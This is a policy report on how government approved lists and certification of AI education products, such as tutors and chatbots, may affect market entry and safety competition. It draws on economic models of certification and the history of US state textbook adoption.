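# How government approved lists affect markets for AI products and competition on safety

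## What an approved list is and what it might do to a market

An approved list, issued or enforced by a public body, names products that have passed an official review. Governments have long kept such lists for school textbooks and office software, and several now keep or propose them for artificial intelligence (AI) products such as tutoring programs, chatbots and diagnostic tools. Schools, agencies and hospitals use the lists to decide what to buy. Because this can limit which companies get to sell, a list meant to protect users may also reshape the market for the products they use.

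Approved lists are meant to help buyers that would struggle to test AI products themselves, such as the Allentown School District, a large urban district in Pennsylvania. Allentown uses Google's Gemini and Coursemojo, an AI program that gives students feedback on their reading work during class. According to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI, but struggle to figure out what's worth it* (2026), the district reviews AI programs in two phases. Vendors must accept that the district owns the chat logs and state that they will not sell student data or train models on it. A lawyer can check those promises in a contract. It is much harder for a district to learn how a tutoring program will answer a twelve-year-old who writes about self-harm, or how often it misunderstands a child who is still learning English. The district would need test cases and people to run them, and would have to repeat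 the tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

The seller usually knows more than the buyer about a product's safety and effectiveness. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described this to Stateline as an "asymmetry" between providers and school districts. Coffey (2026) reported in *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* that districts often rely on the vendors' own data. Mistakes can be expensive. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges.

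An approved list lets one review of a product take the place of many. The Vermont Agency of Education's *H.650 Testimony* (2026) reports that Vermont schools had privacy agreements covering 923 products, through 2,438 separate agreements between a district and a vendor, or about 2.6 per product. If each agreement required its own safety review, districts would carry out 2,438 reviews, while a central reviewer would need only 923. The gap would be wider in a state where more districts buy the same products.

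### Kinds of list

A list is binding if buyers must choose from it or lose funding or permission. Chicago's public schools enforce one through their network, which since December 2025 has blocked outside AI products that the district has not approved. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026) was broader. As introduced, it would have barred all schools in the state from using uncertified student-facing products starting in July 2027.

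Buyers are free to ignore an advisory list. Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S), which Australian and New Zealand education authorities run together, works this way. The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Choosing safer technologies for schools and kura* recommends that schools consult ST4S reports but leaves the decision to them. An advisory list can still work much like a compulsory one. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes an optional state list of approved vendors. Districts could buy from other vendors, but would have to complete a full independent review themselves. A small district without the staff for that might treat the list as binding.

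A new product starts out excluded under a binding approved list but permitted under a list of barred products, because buyers may use anything the latter does not name. News From The States' *Phones, school-issued laptops and AI* drew the same contrast between a "white list" of pre-approved sites and "a black list" of forbidden ones when covering a Utah bill on web filtering for school laptops. Authorities can also bar a whole category. In September 2026 the Los Angeles school district blocked every generative AI tool on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*). New York City adopted a moratorium the same month, according to *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy from the Parabola Center, a campaign group.

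Vendor contract lists record which sellers have signed a common set of terms. The California Student Privacy Alliance keeps a searchable database of vendors that have accepted its standard privacy agreement, so each district doesn't have to negotiate its own. Signing commits a vendor to the terms but doesn't require anyone to examine its product. Utah has gone further with a single supplier. The Utah State Board of Education announced in *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* that Google's Gemini would be available to the state's roughly 680,000 students, with each district free to decline it.

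Finally, a certification mark is a seal that a private body lets a seller display after a review. Many software sellers use SOC 2, a data security audit that a company commissions from an accounting firm, for this purpose. Public rules that require private certification can give it the force of a binding list. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a template for state legislation, would require sellers of AI tools to schools to have SOC 2 certification or equivalent evidence. It would make ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, optional.

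Standards and registers resemble approved lists but don't involve a review. A standard sets out what a product should do and leaves someone else to check. The UK government's guidance for England, *Generative AI* (2025), describes the features that AI products need to be safe in classrooms, and schools may use it to judge products for themselves. A register records who is selling and what they assert about their products. Vermont ended up with a register. According to DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a law firm's review of the legislative session, the state senate dropped certification from the bill and added a two-year moratorium on chatbots in schools, which did not survive either. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *No. 138* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, providers must name their products and attest that each one meets privacy law, but no official has to confirm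 it. Utah also retreated. The Utah Legislature's *Software in Education Amendments* (2026) began as a plan for a state list of approved software with independent verification, but the version that passed asks the state board to study best practices.

### How lists differ in design

Lists of the same kind can work very differently, depending first on who reviews the products. This report uses "certifier" to mean the public or private body that decides whether a product passes. Vermont's original bill gave that role solely to the secretary of state, whose office handles business filings, and the Agency of Education objected that the officials there lacked the relevant expertise. ST4S reviews are done by employees of Education Services Australia, a non-profit company that ST4S describes as owned by Australia's education ministers. A working group of education departments and school networks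 nominates products for review. According to ST4S, the group considers factors including how widely local schools already use a product, what schools are about to buy, and recent incidents. Reviewing widely used products first makes sense for protecting the most students soonest, but it could also put an entrant, a seller trying to get into the market, behind an incumbent, a seller already established there.

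In a seller-pays review, such as a SOC 2 audit, the company under assessment hires and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to keep the client. Public reviewers do not depend on clients in that way, though they may still charge. Vermont's bill set an annual registration fee of $100, and ST4S charges nothing to register for its badge, according to ST4S's *Registering for the Product Badge*. The listing cost is what a seller spends to be reviewed and stay listed, and fees are often the smaller part of it. It also includes staff time spent answering questionnaires, gathering evidence and changing the product, much of which is the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten thousand.

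The certifier must also decide how to express its result. Vermont's bill offered two outcomes, certified or not, with an option to publish the names of products that had failed. The Agency of Education told legislators that such a verdict gives "a false sense of assurance", because a tool's effectiveness depends on how teachers use it. It also complained that the bill made a single decision cover both privacy, which is a matter of legal compliance, and educational quality, which is a matter of professional judgement. ST4S gives each product a risk rating and writes a report on it. School staff in New Zealand can read the report even when the product has no badge. ST4S still sets a pass mark, the level a product must reach to be listed or certified. To earn the badge, a product must be rated "Low risk", "Medium risk" or "Use Responsibly" and meet a restriction on advertising.

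An approved list's effect on safety probably depends most on what the reviewer examines. An ST4S assessment starts with a self-check, which suppliers can repeat until they are ready to apply. They then complete a longer questionnaire on data protection, software development, privacy controls and breaches. They attest that their answers are true and provide supporting documents for some of them. The ST4S team validates the responses and clarifies unclear points with the supplier. This is mainly a review of documents. It can establish that a company has a plan for data breaches, but someone has to use a tutoring program to learn what it tells a distressed child. ST4S has since piloted extra criteria on the security, privacy and safety of AI. The Parabola Center wants districts to go further and demand independent evidence before students use any AI product.

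An approved list also needs a rule for when approval ends. ST4S's *How long is an assessment valid for?* sets the term at two years, or less if the product changes significantly, and requires the supplier to report such changes. Badge holders must repeat the self-check every year. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a school system's authorisation to use an AI tool should lapse after three years unless the evidence supports renewal. Vermont's bill set no expiry date for certification. Bushweller (2025) observed in *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* that an AI policy approved one year will probably need updating the next. An outdated listing is one that still stands although the product or its risks have changed since the review.

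Rules for removing a product before its approval expires are harder to design. The Federation of American Scientists would let states revoke approval from vendors that stop meeting the standards, and ST4S lets vendors use its badge only under a licence agreement. Vermont's bill allowed the attorney general to sue providers but included no procedure for removing a product from the list. A school can keep using a product that has lost an advisory badge, but removal from a binding list may take a program out of classrooms in the middle of a school term, which gives officials a reason to hesitate.

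### Safety competition

Safety competition is rivalry in which sellers gain or keep customers by being safer than others. Suppose a certifier requires every AI tutor to refuse requests for instructions on self-harm in 95 of 100 test conversations. A seller that improves from 80 to 95 to get listed makes students better off, but it is meeting a minimum rather than competing on safety. It competes on safety if it goes on to 99 because districts compare scores and prefer the higher one. Such competition needs buyers who can see differences in safety and act on them.

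Backers of lists often expect this second effect. The Federation of American Scientists argues that an approved-vendor list would lead vendors to compete on transparency and validated performance instead of marketing claims. New Zealand's ministry tells schools that the ST4S badge gives suppliers "a competitive edge", which could describe either effect. A badge distinguishes its holders from other suppliers, but it gives buyers no reason to prefer the safer product among badge holders.

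Sellers can also compete on safety where there is no list. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* sets out ten protections, agreed with the American Federation of Teachers, a union, that any US school district could add to its contract from November 2026. They include a ban on training models with student data and a duty to report breaches within 72 hours. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported the union president saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to follow. If they do so because districts are moving to Microsoft, they would be competing on safety. If all three companies adopt the same ten terms and go no further, the result would look more like a privately negotiated minimum standard.

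### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

Arguments for and against approved lists reduce to four claims about their effects. The most favourable is that lists raise safety, because sellers fix faults in order to pass and the worst products lose their customers. Another is that lists entrench incumbents, because a large company can easily afford a listing cost that may keep a small one out. The Federation of American Scientists favours a list but warns of this risk and recommends compliance help for smaller vendors. The Vermont agency had a related worry that national sellers might skip a small state with its own certification process, leaving its schools with fewer products.

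A third possibility is checklist compliance, in which sellers meet the criteria without improving the quality those criteria were meant to indicate. A company might write an excellent policy on human oversight and leave its AI tutor unchanged. The remaining claim is that outdated listings pile up until buyers can no longer use the list to tell which products are safer.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
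|---|---|---|
| Lists raise safety | Harmful answers and data breaches fall after a list begins, and fall further than in similar places without one | Products perform no better in safety tests after listing than before, and unsafe ones keep their customers |
| Lists entrench incumbents | Fewer entrants make a first sale once the list begins, while entry holds up elsewhere | Entrants keep or increase their share of sales |
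| Lists encourage checklist compliance | Products improve on the reviewed criteria but not in unannounced tests of related hazards | The improvement extends to hazards the reviewers never checked |
| Lists stop informing buyers | In retests partway through the approval term, listed products fail about as often as unlisted ones | Retests confirm the original results, and the certifier promptly delists products that have slipped |

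Several of these can be true of one list. A binding list might remove the most dangerous tutors and shut out small companies in the same year, and a buyer would then have to weigh the two effects. Some observations are also easy to misread. AI models change quickly with or without a list, so a fall in harmful answers is weak evidence that the list worked unless products outside its reach improved less. And if listed products prove safer than unlisted ones, that may be because careful companies chose to apply.

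Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each can settle only part of the matter. Economic theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a fixed listing cost weighs more heavily on a seller with few customers, but not how large the effect is in a given market. Historical cases, such as state textbook adoption or FedRAMP, the US programme that reviews cloud services for federal agencies, can document what officials and sellers did over many years, but they rarely show what would have happened without the list. Statistical comparison can estimate the difference a list made, provided that the places or products compared were alike beforehand and that someone measured the outcome of interest. Safety is often harder to measure than prices or the number of sellers, and an effect found among textbooks or hospitals may not carry over to software that changes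 every month. A product test can show directly whether a listed product behaves as its listing implies, but the result holds only for the version tested, and without a comparison it does not show whether the list influenced that behaviour.

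## What economic theory predicts

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of what happens when sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. In its example, used-car buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. Economists call this adverse selection, a process in which worse sellers are more likely to enter a market or seek a mark of approval.

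In the extreme case, the market disappears. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars average 0.5, so buyers will pay at most 0.75. At any other price, too, buyers will pay at most three-quarters of what is asked, so no car sells.

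AI products differ from used cars because their sellers can change the quality. Serving one more school also costs a software company little, so a careful company may stay in the market and spend less on safety. Akerlof described this incentive too. When buyers judge by average quality, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers instead of the one that paid for it. If school districts cannot tell which AI tutor is safer, a company that spends $1 million improving how its tutor responds to talk of self-harm can charge no more than a rival that spent nothing.

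Some remedies don't require government action. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and to brand names, which let disappointed buyers punish a company by avoiding its other products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that build products on someone else's AI model. These companies bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the model provider's investment in safety. This result depends on sellers bearing the cost of failures, which the maker of an AI tutor doesn't do if the tutor gives a pupil harmful advice and nobody traces the harm to it.

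Safe sellers might also prove their safety voluntarily, provided that proof costs almost nothing. The safest seller publishes its test results to stand out. Buyers then assume that any silent seller is second-safest at best, so the second-safest publishes too, and so on down the ranking. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace this "unraveling" argument to several economists writing around 1980.

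*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) analyzes what happens when an honest certifier charges a fee. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. With a fee of 0.10, sellers with quality below 0.20 do not apply. Buyers expect an uncertified product to be worth 0.10, so a seller at exactly 0.20 gains 0.10 from certification and pays all of it to the certifier. With a fee of 0.25, half of all sellers do not apply.

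When a certifier can tell better sellers from worse ones, the better sellers apply. If the certifier only collects promises, a bad seller can pass as easily as a good one and may have more to gain from the mark. The mark could then attract the worse sellers. This possibility motivated a study of the TRUSTe privacy seal, which is covered in the section on private certification marks.

### Minimum standards

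A binding list sets a minimum standard, and Akerlof's example shows how that could revive a market. Suppose an inspector bars every car of quality below 0.4. At a price of 1.2, owners offer cars between 0.4 and 1.2, which average 0.8 and are worth 1.2 to buyers. Owners can now sell two-fifths of all cars, whereas before they could sell none.

Raising the minimum to two-thirds lets every permitted car sell, provided there are enough buyers. Traders then get 89% of the gains they would make if everyone could see quality. A minimum of 1.5 allows only a quarter of the cars to be sold and yields 44% of those gains. In this example, a moderate minimum does much better than none, but a very strict one loses much of the benefit.

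Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, assumed that better suppliers have better alternatives, so they leave first when pay reflects only average quality. A minimum quality standard raises average quality and the price, which draws some of them back, but it also removes low-quality products that some buyers would have wanted at a low price. Leland concluded that minimum standards raise total welfare (the combined gains of buyers and sellers) in a number of cases. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, the case for such standards is strongest where buyers care greatly about quality and do not buy much less when prices rise, and where suppliers can improve quality cheaply.

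Leland also acknowledged that certification would probably work better than exclusion, since it informs buyers without taking products away. This is a reason to prefer an advisory list to a binding one, at least where buyers bear the consequences of their own choices. The argument is weaker for schools, because students bear the consequences when a district chooses a bad AI tutor.

Leland warned that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high. A high pass mark keeps rivals out and prices up, so an authority should be careful about letting established AI companies write its criteria. Metzger showed in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs, the market doesn't necessarily supply too little quality and licensing isn't always desirable. An AI company with a strong engineering team may well find safety cheaper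 than its rivals do, so Leland's case for a minimum standard doesn't automatically carry over to AI products.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models a market in which a minimum quality standard improves even products that already exceed it. Two firms first pay a fixed cost to develop quality, then compete on price. When the minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, the two products become more alike and price competition increases. The higher-quality firm then raises its own quality to set its product apart, but the gap remains smaller than before. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every consumer is better off. Ronnen thought the argument for a minimum was even stronger for safety products, which also benefit people other than the buyer.

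The gain in total welfare depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed development costs but had firms choose how much to sell, with prices adjusting afterwards. In this model, a mild minimum standard reduces total welfare. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that both firms lose profit and that their losses exceed consumers' gains. Average quality still rises in Valletti's model, so an authority that cares more about pupils' safety than sellers' profits might accept the welfare loss. Price competition probably describes school software better, however, because a company can add users without building production capacity.

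With three firms, a minimum standard can affect quality differently. Pezzino describes an earlier model by Carlo Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. The weakest firm improves to meet the minimum, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead of it. This tougher competition makes top quality less profitable for the best firm, so it lowers its quality, and average quality falls. In Pezzino's own version, where firms choose quantities, average quality rises but the top firm barely reacts. For each unit of quality that the minimum adds to the weakest product, the best product gains about 0.012 units and the middle one loses about 0.010.

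All these models of competing firms assume that buyers can see quality. The better firm improves its product because customers will notice the improvement and pay for it. If districts can see only whether a product is on the list, the firm loses this incentive.

A minimum safety standard can also weaken safety at another stage of production. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. A regulator announces minimum safety investments, the company moves before the specialists, and they share the revenue. As the title indicates, weak rules can backfire, possibly because the company leaves safety work to the specialists, knowing that the law will make them do it. A school's approved list may have this problem if it is based on reviews of the tutoring company but not the underlying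 model.

### Why products cluster at the pass mark

The invented certifier described earlier requires an AI tutor to refuse requests for self-harm instructions in 95 of 100 test conversations. If going from 95 to 99 would cost a seller $300,000, but districts see only the word "approved", the seller would win no extra contracts by improving and has no commercial reason to pay for it. A seller at 80 will improve to 95 if the new sales cover the cost, and otherwise drop out. Approved products therefore cluster at or just above the pass mark.

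Some of those products may once have been better, so a list can make the best products worse even as it improves the worst. Before the list, a seller might have kept its tutor at 99 because a few careful districts ran their own tests. If those districts stop testing because of the list, the seller can let the tutor slip to 95 without losing their business.

Random variation in test results gives cautious sellers a reason to aim slightly above the pass mark. For example, an AI tutor might have to refuse at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen prohibited requests to pass. A tutor that refuses 95% of such requests in general would fail about 38% of the time, while one that refuses 98% would fail less than 2% of the time. Unlimited retakes remove most of this incentive, because the 95% tutor has about a 94% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

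Publishing scores would give sellers a reason to exceed the standard, but it could discourage some from applying. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, compares two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product has met a standard, and the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives its exact energy use. Asseyer and Weksler likewise find that a regulator that wants buyers to be well informed may prefer a less precise test, because more sellers will then seek certification. This matters mainly for advisory lists, because a binding list can publish exact scores and still attract applicants, who need the listing to do business at all.

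### Certifiers with interests of their own

In the models so far, the certifier is honest and competent. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied what a certifier would reveal if it sought only profit. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only that a product exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still keep much of the value of the trade. Buyers assume the worst of any seller without a certificate, so sellers pay for one even when it reveals very little. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal quality in full.

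A public certifier need not behave this way, because it does not have to maximise profit, but it may still depend on fees. *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, an article on environmental labels, considers a certifier that cares about both its own revenue and social welfare, and finds that the more weight it puts on revenue, the more reason it has to mislead consumers. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose their quality, even a profit-seeking certifier leads them to raise it, though not as far as they would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

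In Strausz's model, a certifier can take a bribe to approve a bad product and save itself the cost of testing. Economists call this capture, and the bribe need not be cash. Strausz mentions the auditor Arthur Andersen, which allegedly received lucrative side business from Enron in exchange for favourable audits. He also mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 improper tests for mad cow disease, which forced the German government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

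Reputation is what keeps the certifier honest. Buyers discover a product's true quality after using it, and once they catch the certifier in a lie they never trust it again. The certifier therefore compares one bribe now with all its future fees. It stays honest if

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

where p is the fee, c is the cost of a test, λ is what the certifier gets from each dollar of bribe, and δ is the value it puts today on a dollar of profit in the next period. Fees and costs are fractions of the value of the best product. If testing is free and bribes keep their full value, a fee of 0.10 keeps the certifier honest only if it values next period's dollar at 92 cents or more. At a fee of 0.25, 86 cents is enough. If each test costs 0.10, the threshold at that higher fee goes back up to 91 cents.

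Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, which add to the cost of getting listed. He also found that honesty is easier to sustain with one certifier than with several, because a certifier that handles all the work has more future business to lose. His result therefore favours concentration, whereas Lizzeri's favours competition because it gives buyers fuller information. The weakest assumption for AI safety is that buyers learn the truth about a product after using it. A school district may never find out that an AI tutor mishandled a conversation with one distressed child, and a certifier that nobody can catch being dishonest risks little damage to its reputation. A public reviewer that charges no fees has none to lose, so its honesty must depend on something else, such as professional norms or outside audits.

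Pass/fail results may make a certifier less prone to capture than detailed scores. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that a certifier that reveals less precise information faces less risk of capture, because vague certificates limit the bribes it can obtain. Detailed scores give sellers a stronger incentive to compete for better results, including by cheating.

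Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, studied sellers who can try one certifier after another. A strict certifier approves only high-quality products and keeps its rejections secret, while a lenient one also approves mediocre products. For example, there might be 200 sellers, half of them with high-quality products, though none knows which half it is in. If 100 go straight to the lenient certifier, it approves 50 good products and 50 mediocre ones. The other 100 try the strict certifier first, which approves 50 and rejects 50, and the rejected sellers then get the lenient mark. That mark is now on 150 products, only a third of them good. As the lenient mark's reputation falls, more sellers try the strict certifier first, which further reduces the share of good products with the lenient mark.

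Farhi and colleagues find that forcing certifiers to publish rejections never hurts sellers as a group but can leave buyers knowing less. Sellers who fear a public rejection may all take the lenient mark, which leaves buyers unable to identify the best products. When sellers in their model can choose how much effort to put into quality, publishing rejections either leaves quality unchanged or lowers it.

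This result requires an easier certification for sellers to fall back on. Vermont's original bill offered none because it had a single certifier. ExcelinEd's template gives sellers more room to shop around because it accepts alternatives to a SOC 2 audit. Farhi and colleagues attribute secrecy to sellers choosing their certifiers, not to sellers paying them. A state could therefore have sellers pay for reviews but assign the assessors itself. There is still an argument for letting sellers request the reviews, which they can do without choosing the assessor. Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, point out that a seller who requests a review signals confidence in its product, whereas a review ordered by a buyer serves only as an inspection.

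### A two-task example of checklist compliance

An honest certifier can still cause harm if it examines only part of what matters. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. This helps explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and workers would respond to bonuses.

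The same reasoning applies to a company preparing for review. A hypothetical AI tutoring company has 100 days of engineering time to divide between hazards that the certifier tests, such as direct requests for self-harm instructions, and hazards that nobody tests, such as hints of distress scattered through a long conversation. Its score on each type is ten times the square root of the days spent, so the first days bring the largest improvements. With no list, the company divides its time equally.

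| Pass mark on tested hazards | Days on tested / untested hazards | Score on tested hazards | Score on untested hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 80 | 64 / 36 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 95 | 90 / 10 | 95 | 31 | 63 |

With a pass mark of 95, the certifier would record an improvement of 24 points even though the product got worse overall. A pass mark of 80 would do much less harm, because the last few points on the tested hazards take the most time to gain.

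The list might still be worthwhile. If the tested hazards do twice as much harm as the untested ones, the strict pass mark gives a better result than no list when scores are weighted by harm. The loss on untested hazards also shrinks if listing brings in enough sales for the company to hire more engineers, although the company would need about 40 extra days of engineering time to meet the strict pass mark and keep its old score on those hazards. Some safety work helps with both tested and untested hazards. A better underlying model, for example, might handle direct requests and scattered hints more safely, so the company would not have to divide its time between them. Checklist compliance is most likely when sellers can pass by doing work that has no other benefit, such as writing policies.

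Certifiers can reduce the problem by changing the test cases without notice, so that sellers can't tell which hazards will count. They can also make passing less valuable, which is roughly what an advisory list does.

### Listing costs and entry

Suppose, in another invented example, that a listing costs every seller $500,000 a year, and that each pupil using a product brings in $10 a year after other costs. A seller with 2 million pupils pays $0.25 per pupil for its listing and keeps $9.75, while a seller with 60,000 pays $8.33 and keeps $1.67. A seller breaks even at 50,000 pupils, so one with 40,000 would lose $100,000 a year and do better to stay off the list.

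The list's design can change that threshold considerably. If the same $500,000 buys a two-year listing, break-even falls to 25,000 pupils. If an entrant has an even chance of passing and can't recover its money after a failure, a one-year listing is worth attempting only if success would bring at least 100,000 pupils. Separate reviews in several states multiply the cost. An incumbent can pay for them out of existing sales, but an entrant with no sales yet has to raise the money first.

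In Strausz's model, the certification fee screens out low-quality sellers because all sellers are the same size and certified products sell at prices that reflect their quality. If sellers differ in size, the cost also screens out small ones, including those with very safe products. A list that drives out small sellers could also reduce competition, and prices might rise. Akerlof similarly warned that institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality tend to be large and can gain power, with harmful effects.

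Minimum standards can affect entrants even when review is free. According to Pezzino, the weaker firm in Ronnen's price-competition model earns more under a minimum because the rule commits it to a quality that customers will pay for. In Valletti's model, both firms earn less. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, considered an entrant that must sink money into its product before it can sell. They found that a regulator does better to limit the incumbent's output than to impose a general minimum, because the limit protects the entrant from price competition and makes investing in quality profitable. Capping Google's share of classrooms would be a much bigger intervention than publishing a list, and few education authorities are likely to try it.

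There is a good case that lists help entrants, because without one a seller may have to satisfy each district separately. Suppose each local review costs the seller $5,000 and a central listing costs $500,000. Reaching 300 districts through local reviews would cost $1.5 million, and the list would save money for any seller that wants to reach more than 100 districts. But a company with a pilot in 20 districts would pay $500,000 instead of $100,000, unless the list is advisory and the company can keep using local reviews.

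Vermont has about 2.6 privacy agreements per product. If safety reviews in a small state followed the same pattern, a central review would save the average seller money only if it cost less than 2.6 times as much as a district's own review. Districts would save staff time either way, but many sellers might not save anything.

Entrants can also gain when buyers believe their claims. Districts already know an incumbent's brand but have only a new company's own claims to rely on, so an official listing may be worth more to the entrant. The section on measured effects covers evidence on this from eBay, which changed the requirements for its seller badge.

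The benefit may come at the expense of sellers who remain unlisted. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certifying some products can make the market for the rest collapse. As the better products get certified, the average quality of the others falls, and buyers may abandon them, as in Akerlof's example. An advisory list could therefore push out small companies that it never formally excluded. The effect on entrants as a group depends on whether the list saves them more, by reducing repeated reviews and the work of earning buyers' trust, than it adds in listing costs. Theory alone cannot settle that.

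### When theory predicts each outcome

The models are least useful for understanding outdated listings, because in each of them a certificate describes the product that the buyer receives. Strausz's model comes closest to covering a changing product. Quality is drawn again in every period, but the certifier also reviews it each time. An AI company can change its product the week after approval, and the section on changing products gives a formula for how quickly a listing then loses its value.

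| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists raise safety | Buyers cannot judge safety themselves; the certifier is honest and can tell safe products from unsafe ones; the pass mark is moderate (Akerlof, Leland). For products above the pass mark to improve too, buyers must see differences among them (Ronnen) | Buyers see only pass or fail; sellers can retake the test freely; a minimum lowers the top product's quality, as in Scarpa's three-firm model |
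| Lists entrench incumbents | Listing costs are high and fixed; each state runs its own review; established sellers help set the pass mark (Leland) | One review replaces many local ones; approval lasts longer; the listing gives unknown sellers credibility |
| Lists encourage checklist compliance | The certifier tests only some hazards; sellers have limited staff; passing is very valuable (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Test cases change without notice; the same safety work reduces tested and untested hazards |
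| Lists stop informing buyers | Products change after review; a profit-seeking monopoly certifier reveals only a minimal standard (Lizzeri); buyers rarely discover bad approvals, so the certifier risks little by granting them (Strausz) | The certifier retests after major changes; users report failures; the certifier has a reputation to lose |

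## The history of state textbook adoption

American states have kept approved lists of school textbooks for well over a century, so there is a long record of how publishers adapted to them. Publishers use the term "adoption state" for a state that reviews textbooks centrally and publishes a list of approved ones. They call the other states "open territories" because districts there choose their own textbooks.

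State textbook adoption spread after the Civil War. According to the Fordham Institute's *The Mad, Mad World of Textbook Adoption* (2004), former Confederates distrusted northern publishers and wanted schoolbooks with their own version of the war. Publishers responded by printing separate books for the South and the North. *Research on the Textbook Selection Process in the United States of America* (Watt, 2009), a review of about 80 years of studies, also points to reformers who thought that teachers lacked the skill to choose books and that publishers were greedy and corrupt. The number of adoption states rose from 18 in the mid-1890s to 25 in the mid-1920s, when most of their lists named a single book for each subject and grade. By 1950 two-thirds of adoption states offered a choice of titles for most subjects.

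These states may not have set out to improve the books. Watt describes a 1985 analysis of the laws of all 22 states that then had lists. The laws contained many rules on prices and publishers' contracts, but none stated a purpose or included a way to identify books that met a standard of quality.

### How a review runs

Texas had the best-documented process. *Textbook Selection* (2002), a report by the House Research Organization of the Texas House of Representatives, covered the review of new social studies books as it happened.

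| Step | What happens | Dates for social studies books (from 2002 on, as planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Call for submissions | The elected State Board of Education issues a "proclamation" inviting bids | March 2000 |
| Bids and samples | Publishers declare that they will bid, then send in their books | December 2001 to spring 2002 |
| Committee review | Panels made up mainly of teachers check each book against the state curriculum and look for errors | Summer 2002 |
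| Public hearing | Members of the public point out errors, which publishers can dispute before the education commissioner | September 2002 |
| Board vote | The board lists or rejects each book | November 2002 |
| Correction | Publishers fix the errors they have agreed to fix | By May 2003 |
| District purchase | Districts order from the list and schools start using the books | 2003–04 school year |

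More than three years passed between the call for textbooks and their use in classrooms. Texas normally extended its six-year contracts by two years, so a book written for a call issued in 2000 could still be in use in 2011.

The Texas board kept two lists. Books on the "conforming" list covered every element of the state curriculum, and those on the "nonconforming" list covered at least half. Books on both lists had to be free of factual errors. The state paid the full price of any listed book but at most 70% of the price of an unlisted one, and districts generally ordered only conforming books. Before a 1995 law, the state paid nothing towards unlisted books, and most districts said they could not afford to buy them without state money, according to *Texas Debates ‘Open Market’ For Textbooks* (Diegmueller, 1995). The list was therefore binding in practice, even though no law forbade other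 books.

California reviewed books only up to eighth grade but put them through more committees. *The Textbook Conundrum* (2001), a paper from the Center for Education Reform, which campaigns for school choice, describes separate panels for teaching content, scholarly accuracy and "social content", which included how books portrayed women and ethnic groups. Districts had to spend 70% of their state money for materials in those grades on listed products, unless they obtained a waiver.

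### Influence on books sold in other states

Few publishers could spend millions developing a series and then do without sales in the largest adoption states. California, Texas and Florida made up as much as a third of the $4.3 billion national market in 2004, according to the Fordham Institute. The House Research Organization wrote in 2002 that publishers generally found it uneconomical to produce separate versions for these states, so the version made for one of them usually became the national one. Gilbert Sewall, director of the American Textbook Council, which monitors textbooks, told Diegmueller that the country's leading American history textbooks were mostly ones Texas had adopted in 1991.

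Sewall's observation could mean that Texas shaped the market, or that it chose books that would have sold well anyway. Watt found little data behind the many claims of a "Texas effect". The only study with extensive data compared the geography books on every adoption state's list. Few other states had adopted the books Texas chose in 1982, and when Texas brought in a new curriculum, its 1983 choices moved closer to other states' choices. But geography is a small and fairly uncontroversial subject, and Texas may have had more influence over history or biology books.

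California had asked publishers to show that their math books covered ten topics, but by 1987 it asked for only three. Education Week (1987) took this as a sign that the state was realising it could not completely change books made for a national market. Several large districts had "preselected" their math books before the state finished its own selection.

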